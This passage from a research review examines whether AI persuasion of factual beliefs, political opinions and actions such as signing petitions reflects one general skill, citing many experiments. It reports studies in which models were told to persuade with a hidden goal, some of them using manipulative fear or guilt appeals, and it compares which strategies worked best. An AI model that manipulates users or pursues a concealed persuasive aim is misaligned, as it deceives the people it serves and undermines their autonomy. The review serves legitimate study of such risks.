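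David Rand, a senior author on the US study, told Scientific American that the result was "not a huge effect". A commentary in *Science* on that study and the UK experiments, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, described AI as effective at persuasion but not extraordinary.

### Against debaters and canvassers

An AI might shift opinions only because almost anyone could do so in a ten-minute conversation. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with increasingly skilled humans in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political opinions, the models had instructions to rely on information.

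| Human persuaders | Humans' effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance.

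The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as theirs. Normally, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under these limits, the difference between them was 0.0 percentage points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

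Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects on opinion. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and people were very poor at telling when a partner's claims were false.

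This is good evidence that the amount of information matters, although the restrictions changed the length and timing of messages as well as the number of claims. It is weaker evidence that each claim adds the same amount. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 pp per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 pp, but the effect fell by only 4.2 pp. Extra claims probably add less when a conversation already has many. If the number of claims explains the whole drop, each doubling of that number added about 2.6 pp.

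The coached debaters' success is harder to explain. Coaching raised their number of claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made only four or five. They still did as well as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Either skilled humans persuade more with each claim, or they have other ways of persuading that counting claims doesn't measure.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from the same firm to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had spent seven years fundraising for the charity, but the AI raised about 15 pence more from each person's £1 bonus than the canvassers did. This shows that AI can beat professionals at getting people to act, as well as at changing their opinions, although most or all of each effect had faded when the researchers surveyed people again months later. It doesn't show that the same skill produced both effects, because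 the researchers gave the AI a different strategy for donations, based on what each gift would achieve.

### When conversation and tailoring add nothing

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit poorly with one version of the general view. Its two experiments, run in May 2024, used GPT-4 to argue against people's existing opinions. Participants discussed or read about immigration in one experiment (1,862 people) and the role of teachers' political views in school classrooms in the other (1,819 people).

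The researchers compared four approaches and expected each to work better than the one before:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's characteristics and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn *motivational interview*, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons to change.

The approaches did not rank in the expected order. Most shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 pp, and they changed willingness to vote for a candidate with the matching position by a similar amount. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no detectable effect. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 pp, so tailoring and conversation could have added a little, but less than the researchers had expected.

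These results count against the idea that a general power to persuade comes from conversation itself, meaning answering doubts and adapting to the listener. A quiz partner does both when chatting about each question. But the results fit the idea that the power comes from information. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were similar across the four approaches, and similar arguments had similar effects. The weakest approach was also the one in which the AI gave people no new information.

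In the 2025 UK experiments, conversation did have an advantage over a single message, of 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points. The UK result may differ from the American one because the UK conversations were longer, which left room for more claims. They lasted nine minutes on average, compared with a few minutes at most in the American experiments. The studies also used different models and issues, so this explanation is only a guess.

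Argyle and colleagues found another limit to how far persuasion spreads. People moved closer to their opponents on policy, but mostly did not come to see them as more reasonable or more deserving of respect. The exceptions were the two kinds of conversation about schools, in which the AI often argued directly for tolerance.

### Do quizzes and political arguments reward the same skill?

Some findings suggest that persuasion works similarly in factual quizzes and in debates. Reasons matter in quizzes too. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, far more people gave up a correct answer after a conversation than after simply being told the wrong one. Knowledge also seems to help people resist in both settings. In the quizzes, people who were confident and right were hard to mislead. In the debater experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 percentage points among people who knew more about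 the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

But the number of claims can hardly work in the same way in a three-minute quiz question. Claude's messages in Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz were about a tenth as long as the AI's political messages, and a question about the capital of Vanuatu doesn't call for 37 claims. Schoenegger and colleagues attribute part of the models' success to confident wording. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find the same pattern in political conversations. Their AI used emphatic words such as "absolutely" less often than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for differences in wording did not reduce its lead. If persuasion depends on confident wording in quizzes but on information in political arguments, a developer could improve a model at one without improving it at the other.

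AI has beaten humans at changing quiz answers, shifting opinions and raising money. This makes a general advantage over humans plausible, but it doesn't show that the best AI at one of these tasks is also the best at the others. Similarly, adults beat toddlers at both chess and the high jump, but among adults, good chess players are not especially likely to be good jumpers.

Comparing models across both kinds of test requires using the same models in each, and the existing studies have few models in common. In Canada, Lin and colleagues detected no difference between GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out differences of several points. That comparison did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better than DeepSeek in the quiz.

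The best evidence on ranking is still the set of automated tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues, in which the average correlation between eight reliable rankings was 0.25. Suppose that every pair of tests had exactly this correlation. A single common factor would then account for

**(1 + 7 × 0.25) / 8 ≈ 34%**

of the variation in models' scores. That would be a real general power to persuade, but a weak one, and two-thirds of the variation would depend on the particular test.

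## The case that people accept facts and keep their opinions

Most of the AI experiments on politics measured how far opinions moved after a whole conversation, so they can't show what any single fact contributed. Older research, most of it without AI, can show this because researchers correct one mistaken belief and then check whether a related opinion has changed. Usually the belief changes a good deal but the opinion barely moves. If that were true of all facts and opinions, a model could be very good at changing people's factual answers and still have little political influence.

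### Fact-checks during two presidential campaigns

Nyhan and colleagues' 2016 crime experiment was a tough test for a fact-check. It included 1,203 people from a polling company's panel and 2,983 from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Besides the control group, one group read Donald Trump's claims about crime uncorrected, and three read them with the FBI figures that contradicted him. For one of these three, the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the figures. For another, Manafort both rejected the figures and suggested that the FBI was untrustworthy because it had not recommended charges against Hillary Clinton.

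Manafort's objections undid only part of the correction. In the polling sample, the fact-check alone lowered Trump supporters' answers on the crime question by 0.86 points. With Manafort's attack on the FBI added, the drop was 0.52 points, or about 60% as large. Although their answers moved towards the federal crime statistics, Trump supporters also tended to rate those statistics and the article as less accurate when the article included the fact-check.

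On a scale from 1 to 5, Trump supporters who had read his claims challenged rated him 0.10 points lower in one sample and 0.21 points lower in the other than supporters who had read them unchallenged. Chance could explain either difference. Pooling the samples gives a difference of roughly −0.16 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.03. The results are therefore consistent with a small loss of support, but not with one close to the shift of almost a full point in beliefs about crime.

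The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate. The researchers asked 1,546 people to watch it and afterwards showed them Trump's statement that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. On a five-point scale measuring belief that unemployment had risen, this information lowered scores by 0.54 points among Trump's supporters and by 0.34 among Clinton's.

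Five days later, the fact-check had one effect besides the change in factual belief. Trump's supporters were less inclined to say that he had won the debate, by 0.15 points on a scale where they would otherwise have averaged 0.69 and Clinton's supporters 0.02. But Trump's supporters liked him about as much as before and still planned to vote for him.

Trump was an unusual subject, since his supporters already knew that he exaggerated and had presumably accepted it. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, tested a much wider range of claims. In the last two months of the 2020 campaign, they ran eight experiments with 17,681 people, using 21 false stories then circulating. For each story, they randomly assigned people to see nothing, the false story alone, or the story followed by a fact-check from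 PolitiFact.

The false stories raised belief in their claims by an average of 4.3 points on a 0–100 scale, and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5. The researchers also asked how warmly people felt, from 0 to 100, towards the politician or group the story was about. After a story that the judge Amy Coney Barrett had once made homophobic remarks, for example, they asked about Barrett. On average, the false stories and the fact-checks each changed these feelings by less than half a point.

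For the fact-checks, that means attitudes changed by less than 0.05 points per point of change in belief, which is the middle link of the path model. The effects on feelings went in the expected direction, so the link may not be zero. But a fact-check that moved belief by 10 points would move feelings by at most half a point. A lie about a politician and its correction had similarly little effect on her reputation.

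### Immigrants, elections and the other party

Feelings about politicians might be especially hard to change during a campaign, but opinions about immigration seem to resist facts too. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) studied what happens when non-Hispanic Americans learn the true size of the immigrant population. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* lists their work among several studies in which such information did little to change attitudes.

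The latter paper also reports an experiment on what people do with the information instead. In January 2022, researchers asked Americans what share of Mexican immigrants received food stamps, a government benefit for buying food, and what share should be allowed to. They told participants that 8.6% of white Americans received them. A random half then learned that the figure for Mexican immigrants was about 15%. The analysis covers 962 people and focuses on those who had guessed too high.

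These people lowered their estimates but did not become more willing to increase immigration or fund food stamps. The researchers had thought they might switch to worrying about immigrants' effect on culture, but they did not. The researchers' other idea was that people would lower the threshold for what they considered too many. Someone who objects that 40% of immigrants are on benefits, and learns that the figure is 15%, might decide that even 15% is too many.

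The evidence that people changed their standards is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Among everyone who had guessed too high, the correction lowered the share of immigrants they would allow on food stamps by 2.8 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). A clear drop of 9.8 points appeared only among those whose guesses had been furthest off, a group that the researchers had not planned to analyse separately. Even in that group, people who had seen the correction would allow, on average, about 34% of Mexican immigrants to receive food stamps, more than twice the share who actually received them. They may have lowered their answers only because they had just read a low number.

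Another possibility is that people treat a correction as information about only one case. In *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, Carey, Chun and colleagues tested this after Arizona's 2022 election for governor, which Republican Kari Lake narrowly lost to Katie Hobbs. Lake and her allies said ballot-printing problems in Maricopa County were part of a plot to suppress conservative votes. The researchers showed about half of 2,896 Americans a fact-check explaining that the problems had not been confined to conservative areas, and showed the rest an article about birdwatching.

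On four-point scales, the fact-check lowered belief in the printing story by 0.27 points and belief that Hobbs had won by fraud by only 0.06. It made no detectable difference to confidence in the 2022 or 2020 national elections, or to beliefs about how common fraud was. More than half of participants had already given the highest confidence rating, so their ratings could not rise, but the researchers found no sign that people who started lower reacted differently.

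In this case, at least, the fact about printers in one county may have had little effect because it was weak evidence for a broader conclusion about vote-counting in the other 49 states. A careful statistician would barely change her mind either, so it would be unfair to call these participants irrational.

### Beliefs about the other party

Many Americans are badly wrong about their political opponents. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites a survey in which people guessed that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year (the true figure was 2.2%) and that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual (the true figure was 6%). It also describes earlier experiments in which correcting such errors reduced hostility between the parties, and others in which accurate information about opponents' views reduced support for political violence.

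Those results are the main challenge to the idea that people accept facts and keep their opinions, but they have not held up consistently. In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, Druckman (2023) reports an experiment in which corrections had no effect when people also saw competing information, as they would in any real campaign. In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) reexamined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence that corrections work to be weak.

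They then ran new experiments with 2,846 people, changing what Americans believed about the other party's make-up, its policy views and its support for undemocratic practices. These changes had no consistent effect on people's hostility, their support for violence or their own support for undemocratic practices. According to the journal's summary, *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), some participants saw false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought. They accepted the statistics but became no more hostile. This is the closest result in this literature to a deceptive quiz, which the persuader would have passed without increasing hostility.

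Dias and colleagues also followed 9,810 people for a year. Individuals' estimates of the percentage of opponents who supported violence or undemocratic practices often changed by 16 to 23 points between surveys, while their hostility stayed fairly stable. The researchers infer that these perceptions are too weakly held to be an important cause of hostility. Another possible explanation is that people who have never thought about the percentage guess differently each time, even if their underlying impression that the other side is dangerous never changes. A correction would then replace the guess but not the impression. Under either explanation, a large change in a numerical answer may be a change in something the person hardly relied on.

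### Why one fact does little and twenty may do a lot

A simple model accounts for much of this. Treat an attitude as a weighted sum of many beliefs:

**attitude = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ**

Each *b* is how good the candidate or policy looks to a person on one point, from 0 to 100. Each *w* is how much that point counts, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a voter rates a candidate on his honesty about crime, his tax plans, his party, his manner, and dozens of other things, and honesty about crime has a weight of 0.02 in the overall rating. If a fact-check lowers the candidate's score for honesty about crime by 20 points, which would be a large effect on a quiz, the overall rating falls by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, a change that few experiments could detect.

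Now suppose a chatbot spends ten minutes making twenty claims against the candidate. It picks topics that voters care about, so their average weight is 0.03, and each claim makes him look 15 points worse on a different topic.

| Persuader (invented) | Beliefs changed | Average weight | Average change per belief | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check | 1 | 0.02 | −20 | −0.4 |
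| Chatbot | 20 | 0.03 | −15 | −9.0 |

The chatbot shifts each belief less than the fact-check does, but has more than twenty times the effect on the rating. Most of this advantage comes from making more claims, and some comes from choosing them well.

This helps reconcile two sets of results. In the UK experiments on AI persuasion, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 percentage points of opinion change. In Coppock and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check changed feelings by less than half a point. These figures are compatible, and the AI's effects were larger partly because it made so many claims.

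The comparison is rough because the UK figure is an association and concerns policies, while the fact-checks concerned politicians and groups. Each extra claim also seems to have less effect than the one before. A better test would correct one, five or twenty beliefs about a candidate and compare the effects on that candidate's rating. Nyhan and colleagues and Coppock and colleagues both suggest that a series of corrections might do more than the single ones they tested.

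An experiment by Bailard, Porter and Gross, described by Carey and colleagues, offers some indirect support. Fact-checks of a variety of Trump's claims about the 2020 election raised confidence in that election. Several corrections there bore on one judgement, whereas in Arizona a single correction would have had to change confidence in elections across the country, and it did not.

It is also hard for an outsider to guess how much a given fact matters to someone's opinion. Carey and colleagues cite research by Thorson and Abdelaaty (2023) in which telling people what refugee policy consists of made them more supportive, while correcting their beliefs about its results did not. Many campaigners would have expected the results to matter more.

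The model oversimplifies by holding the weights and other beliefs fixed while one belief changes. People can give a point less weight once it stops suiting them, or accept a fact and reinterpret it. Carey and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Martin Bisgaard in which people accepted new evidence about the economy but gave the credit or blame to whichever party fitted their existing views. When that happens, adding up the effects of twenty claims will overstate their combined effect.

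A quiz tests only one part of this weighted sum of beliefs, which is how far a persuader can change a belief the researcher has chosen. The model never has to work out which beliefs matter to the person. Almost no one's opinion of a tax or a candidate depends on a fact like the capital of Vanuatu.

### When a corrected fact changed what people did

The best evidence that a single fact can matter comes from Saudi Arabia. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in sessions of 30 with others from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three-quarters guessed too low. (*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports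 largely the same underestimate among students in Riyadh.)

The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched Saudi women with jobs. Among men who were not told the true number, 23% chose the job service. Being told raised the sign-up rate by 9 percentage points. The increase came from the men who had guessed too low. Their sign-up rate was 21% without the information and more than half again as high with it. The information made no difference to the others.

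Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men. The wives of men who had learned the true number were more likely than wives in the control group to have applied for a job outside the home (up 10 points from 6%) and to have had an interview (up 5 points from 1%). Employment also appeared to rise, but the study was too small to be sure. The husbands reported these outcomes, and a man who had heard that his neighbours approved of working wives might have been more willing to mention an application.

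A second experiment largely avoids that problem. A survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, either making calls from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Before they chose, a randomly chosen group learned that 82% of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the mall job by 15 percentage points, from 18%. It also raised the share who turned up to do that job by 11 points, from 15%, according to the company's records.

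So a fact substantially changed the men's behaviour. They hadn't needed to change their opinion, since nearly all of them already thought that women should be free to work. They had been wrong about how other men would see it. In the terms of the path model, the effect mostly went from a belief to an action without passing through the attitude. The researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinion again, so they can't rule out that some were persuaded. The 65 men who had opposed women working did sign up more often after hearing the true number, but there were too few of them to tell whether this was chance.

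The Saudi study therefore contradicts the view that facts don't affect behaviour, but it fits quite well with the view that people keep their opinions. Something similar may happen with political hostility. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes a pilot experiment by You and Lee on Americans who overestimated how much their own party hated the other one. Correcting this reduced both their hostility and their support for violence. Learning what one's own side thinks may matter more than learning about the other side, because it changes what people expect their friends to accept. However, this was only a pilot, and it changed an attitude, hostility, as well as support for violence.

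Bursztyn and Yang (2021), in *Misperceptions about Others*, looked at whether results like the Saudi one are typical. They reviewed 79 papers on what people believe about other people, and compared the effects of corrections on behaviour using a *persuasion rate*. When everyone in the treatment group receives the information and nobody in the control group does, it works out as

**persuasion rate = change in the share who act ÷ share who would not have acted anyway**

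For the Saudi sign-ups, the rate is 9 ÷ 77, or about 12%. Across the studies, rates ranged from 0 to 50%. About half were above 10%, which is high for persuasion research.

Nearly all of the rates above 10% came from studies that measured behaviour immediately after the correction. Many studies that waited longer found small effects or almost none. Bursztyn and Yang caution that the studies with a delay also differed in other ways, and were more often about politics. Some studies measured intended rather than actual behaviour. Bursztyn and Yang suggest that people who lose one reason for a view may rely on another. Someone who learns that immigrants commit less crime than he thought may turn to the belief that they steal jobs.

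### The flu vaccine

Nyhan and Reifler seem to have observed people accepting facts and keeping their opinions. In *Does correcting myths about the flu vaccine work?* (2015), they surveyed 1,000 American adults in autumn 2012 and found that 43% thought the flu vaccine could give you the flu. A randomly chosen third of participants read material from the US public health agency explaining that it can't. Another third read about the dangers of flu, and the rest read nothing.

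Judged by a quiz alone, the correction would have been a clear success. Belief in the myth fell from 39% to 27% among people with little worry about vaccine side effects, and from 70% to 51% among the quarter of participants who were very worried.

But people's stated likelihood of getting vaccinated did not rise. It did not detectably change among those with little worry, and among the very worried, the share who said they were likely to get the vaccine fell from 46% to 27%. The message about the dangers of flu had no detectable effect on belief in the myth or on the intention to get vaccinated. Nyhan and Reifler think the worried participants responded to the correction by thinking of other objections. In the weighted sum, one belief improved while others got worse or began to count for more.

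The fall in intention deserves less trust than the other result. It rests on perhaps 80 worried people in each arm of the experiment, so its size is very uncertain. Later research has also made backfires look rare. None of the fact-checks in Coppock and colleagues' experiments increased belief in the claim it corrected, although those experiments tested beliefs, not intentions.

The finding that intention did not rise is more believable, but the study could easily have missed a small increase. Belief in the myth fell by 12 points among the less worried people. If a quarter of those who gave it up had decided to get vaccinated as a result, intention in that group would have risen by only 3 points, and with a few hundred people in each arm, chance often produces gaps of that size. The researchers also had no record of who later got the vaccine.

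### Facts that a decision was waiting for

The myth about the flu vaccine seems at least as relevant to getting vaccinated as neighbours' opinions are to looking for work. The corrections probably had different effects because of what else stood in the way. Many of the Saudi men approved of women working, had a sign-up form in front of them, and were held back mainly by a mistaken belief about other men. When that belief was corrected, some of them signed up. A person who distrusts vaccines has several reasons not to get one, so losing the weakest reason doesn't change their decision.

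Attitudes can shift by degrees, but a man's decision to sign his wife up is yes or no. A fact can change such a decision only if the person is already close to deciding the other way and the belief matters enough to him to make the difference. This is why the same accurate figure changed what some Saudi men did and had no effect on those who had already guessed it. It also helps explain why the crime figures had so little effect in 2016, since hardly any of Trump's supporters were basing their vote on the homicide rate.

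Facts of this sort are often practical, such as whether a neighbour would disapprove, whether a clinic charges for the jab, or which day the polls are open. A chatbot that gave a committed supporter the wrong polling day could lose her candidate a vote without changing her mind about anything else. A quiz could include questions like these, but a persuader's success with them would better predict votes if the people taking the quiz were about to act on the answers.

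## The case that action has to be measured separately

Married men in Riyadh signed their wives up for a job service after learning what other men thought, and most didn't need to change their own opinion to do so. An AI's requests may also lead people to act without changing their opinions. If so, a model's effect on opinions could be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, and a quiz score, which is further removed from behaviour, could be a worse one. The best evidence comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI models asked people to sign petitions.

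### Real petitions and real money

The two studies, run in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. A computer assigned each person to one of eight causes, each with a real petition from a campaign group. The causes included electoral reform, facial recognition, the treatment of pigs on farms and the right of asylum seekers to work. About four in five people then talked to a model instructed to get them to sign the petition without revealing this aim. The rest chatted about a neutral topic. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

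Afterwards, everyone could sign, which required opening a separate page, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the group and submitting the form. The researchers counted only those who finished, so the result measures behaviour and not just willingness.

| What people did | Study | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | First | +12.8 pp |
| Signed the petition | Second | +19.7 pp |
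| Gave some of their bonus to the group | First | +4.9 pp of the bonus (about 8p) |
| Clicked up to 100 times to earn money for the group | First | +2.3 clicks (about 7p) |
| Left the group's money with it instead of switching to another charity | First | +11.3 pp |
| Directed 25p to the group instead of elsewhere | Second | +6.1 pp |

The clicking result is fragile, since it depended partly on a petition about child poverty. Without that petition, chance could explain it.

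These acts required little sacrifice. Signing took about a minute, and donors gave away money they had only just received. People were also paid to have the conversation, which a campaign could not usually arrange.

The AI in the petition study was told to get signatures, so any donations or tedious clicking were side effects. That may be why it had smaller effects on them than on signing, though its influence might also fade as acts take more money or effort. When Hackenburg and colleagues later told an AI to ask for donations to Save the Children, the share of a £1 bonus that people gave rose by 21.3 percentage points, more than four times the 4.9 points in the petition study. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different charities, bonuses and models. Still, it suggests that an AI's effect on an act depends a good deal on whether the AI asks for it.

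### The prompts that changed minds did not collect the most signatures

In the first petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each of five models three kinds of prompt, for a total of 15 conditions. One kind told the model to use information about the issue, and another told it to use information about the campaign group. They drew the third at random from a pool of 200 persuasion prompts.

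The prompt for information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. But it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the random prompts. Anyone choosing between them by their effect on opinions would therefore have picked the information prompt, even though it was no better at getting people to sign.

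The second study tested eight strategies on about 1,000 people each: emotional activation, implementation intentions, identity labelling, commitment escalation, anticipated regret, information about the issue, information about the impact of individual actions, and "Mega", which let the model combine the other seven. Information about the issue was again among the best at raising support, but it was the worst at getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 pp, compared with an average of about 20 pp for the other seven. Mega raised it the most (23.7 pp), followed by implementation intentions (21.2 pp) and commitment escalation (20.6 pp).

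After the conversation, people also rated how much they had learned from it. In the first study, the conditions in which people reported learning more also tended to raise support more, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between learning and the effect on signing was −0.15. In the second study, the figures were 0.85 and −0.16. This fits the earlier finding that AI shifts political opinions largely by supplying information, but it is no evidence that information also gets people to sign.

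Whatever the correlation across strategies, the results suggest that the AI can change behaviour while barely changing opinions. Some of the eight strategies had no detectable effect on support for the petition, and the weakest raised it by only 0.02 standardised units, but every strategy raised signing by at least 16.2 percentage points.

It is less clear what made people sign. The control group talked about subjects such as recycling or fluoride, so the other participants differed from them both in having just spent seven minutes on the cause and in having an AI try to persuade them. Perhaps thinking about caged pigs for that long is enough to make some people sign. That would fit with the finding that all eight strategies had rather similar effects on signing. A neutral conversation about the petition would have been a useful extra control.

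### How much a correlation of 0.05 can rule out

The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across the first study's 15 conditions and 0.18 across the second study's eight strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues sometimes describe the effects as "uncorrelated" and sometimes say, more safely, that they found no evidence of a correlation.

The usual way to find the range of true correlations compatible with an observed correlation *r* is to convert *r* to a scale on which chance errors are roughly symmetrical:

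**z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)**

Here *n* is the number of conditions. For the first study, *z* is 0.050 and the standard error is 1/√12, or 0.289. The range within 1.96 standard errors of *z* is −0.516 to 0.616, which converts back to correlations of −0.47 to 0.55. The same calculation gives the following intervals for the other correlations.

| Effects or ratings compared | Conditions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
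|---|---|---|---|
| Support and signing, first study | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Support and signing, second study | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Support and signing, both studies pooled | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |
| Learning and support, first study | 15 | 0.87 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| Learning and signing, first study | 15 | −0.15 | −0.62 to 0.39 |
| Learning and support, second study | 8 | 0.85 | 0.36 to 0.97 |
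| Learning and signing, second study | 8 | −0.16 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

These studies had many participants but few conditions, and the number of conditions is what matters for this question. The second study's results are compatible with a strong positive link between support and signing, a strong negative one, or none. Pooling the two studies helps a little if both estimate the same underlying correlation, but a correlation of 0.5 is still possible, and a proxy that good would be quite useful to a developer.

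Random error also pulls observed correlations towards zero. Each condition in the first study had only about 430 people, so chance alone would scatter its signing rate by roughly 2 pp. Suppose that the true effects on signing also varied by about 2 pp from one condition to the next. Half of the variation that the researchers saw would then be noise, and a true correlation of 0.6 would tend to show up as

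**0.6 × √0.5 ≈ 0.42**

even if they had measured the effects on support perfectly. If the true effects varied less than that, the observed correlation would be smaller still. In the extreme case where every prompt was equally good at getting signatures, there would be nothing for support to predict.

Noise was less of a problem in the second study. The researchers' test for differences between the eight strategies gave a statistic of 22.42, compared with an expected average of 7 if all had been equally effective. That implies about 69% of the variation in signing effects was real ((22.42 − 7) / 22.42). Noise would therefore shrink a true correlation of 0.6 only to about 0.5. The second study's limitation is that it had only eight strategies.

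Finding no evidence of a link is therefore much weaker than showing that no link exists. The two studies can't rule out a moderate link, but they do count against a very strong one. With as much noise as in the example, a true correlation of 0.9 would have shown up in the first study as about 0.64, which is above the top of its interval.

The results for learning are firmer. In the first study, the interval for learning and support lies entirely above the interval for learning and signing. Noise in the signing rates would not easily explain so large a gap, since it would have reduced a correlation of 0.87 to about 0.62, still well above 0.39. The remaining doubt is about what the ratings mean, because people who have just changed their minds may say they learned a lot to justify the change.

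The researchers planned these comparisons only for the second study. In the first, they looked for the pattern after collecting the data. The second study found the same pattern with mostly new prompts and two new models out of four, which makes the pattern more believable, but the second study also has the widest intervals.

### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish between persuading people to change sides and *mobilisation*, which means getting people who already agree to act. The petition experiments suggest that the AI did both, but mostly to different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on signing were concentrated among participants who had strongly supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on attitudes among everyone else.

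The researchers checked whether part of this pattern was an artefact of the 7-point scale, since someone who starts at 7 can't become more supportive, however persuasive the AI is. They concluded that this limit did not explain the difference, but the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

Mobilisation can make a ranking of chatbots by opinion change differ from a ranking by action. In an invented example, a town of 1,000 people has 400 who support a petition and 600 who don't. Without a chatbot, 30% of the supporters and 5% of the others would sign, making 150 signatures. One chatbot changes nobody's opinion but doubles the supporters' signing rate to 60%, which adds 120 signatures. A second chatbot persuades 100 of the 600, who then sign at a rate of 30% instead of 5%, which adds 25. The second chatbot ranks higher on opinion change, but the first adds almost five times as many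 signatures.

In an election, getting a supporter to the polls adds one vote to a candidate's margin, while converting an opponent's voter adds two, because the opponent also loses one. Mobilisation can still matter more if it is easier to achieve. A study that measures only opinions will not detect it, nor will it detect the reverse, in which a chatbot persuades supporters that voting is not worth the trouble.

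*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested a chatbot that tried to change opinions on US support for Ukraine without asking for anything else. In December 2024, GPT-4o argued for keeping aid at its current level, the middle of a 7-point scale, while a control group had a neutral chat about the same subject. All 811 participants had started above or below the middle, and the persuasive chatbot moved them 0.39 points closer to it than the neutral one did.

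At the end, people could click through to contact their representative in Congress and copy a ready-made message. Very few did, and the difference between the groups was not significant. With some 400 people in each group and a click rate of perhaps 3%, the study could have detected an effect only if the rate had nearly doubled. A chatbot arguing for the status quo is also unlikely to prompt people to write to Congress. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter found no significant effect of AI, human persuaders or written arguments on how much of $1 people gave to someone who disagreed with them.

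### Policy, investments and supplements

The petition studies covered one kind of request in one country. Akbulut and colleagues studied public policy, finance and health in the UK, the United States and India. Participants gave their initial view on a 0–100 scale, then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or, in the control group, read the one-sided cards. Afterwards, they gave their view again and had the chance to act on it.

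The study used two versions of the AI, both with a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy. The researchers told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to deceive people or make things up.

They counted a belief as *strengthened* if someone who started neutral or on the AI's side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as *switched* if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. The table compares the cards with the AI told to manipulate, using shares calculated from the paper's counts. The differences come from unrounded figures, and the last column uses the researchers' own tests.

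| Domain | Outcome | Cards | AI | Difference (pp) | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 56% | +9 | Yes |
| Policy | Belief switched | 31% | 49% | +18 | Yes |
| Policy | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 40% | +7 | Yes |
| Policy | Gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | +3 | No |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17% | 49% | +32 | Yes |
| Finance | Belief switched | 35% | 65% | +30 | Yes |
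| Finance | Asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 20% | +3 | No |
| Finance | Invested a bonus | 52% | 62% | +10 | Yes |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 59% | +1 | No |
| Health | Belief switched | 46% | 55% | +9 | Yes |
| Health | Asked to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | +1 | No |
| Health | Gave up part of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 11% | +1 | No |

In the policy experiments, people discussed a question such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. The AI changed their beliefs and made them more willing to sign a petition, but it did not clearly increase donations. These were weaker measures of action than those in the petition studies. People only had to say they would sign anonymously, and the organisations asking for donations did not exist, although participants thought they did.

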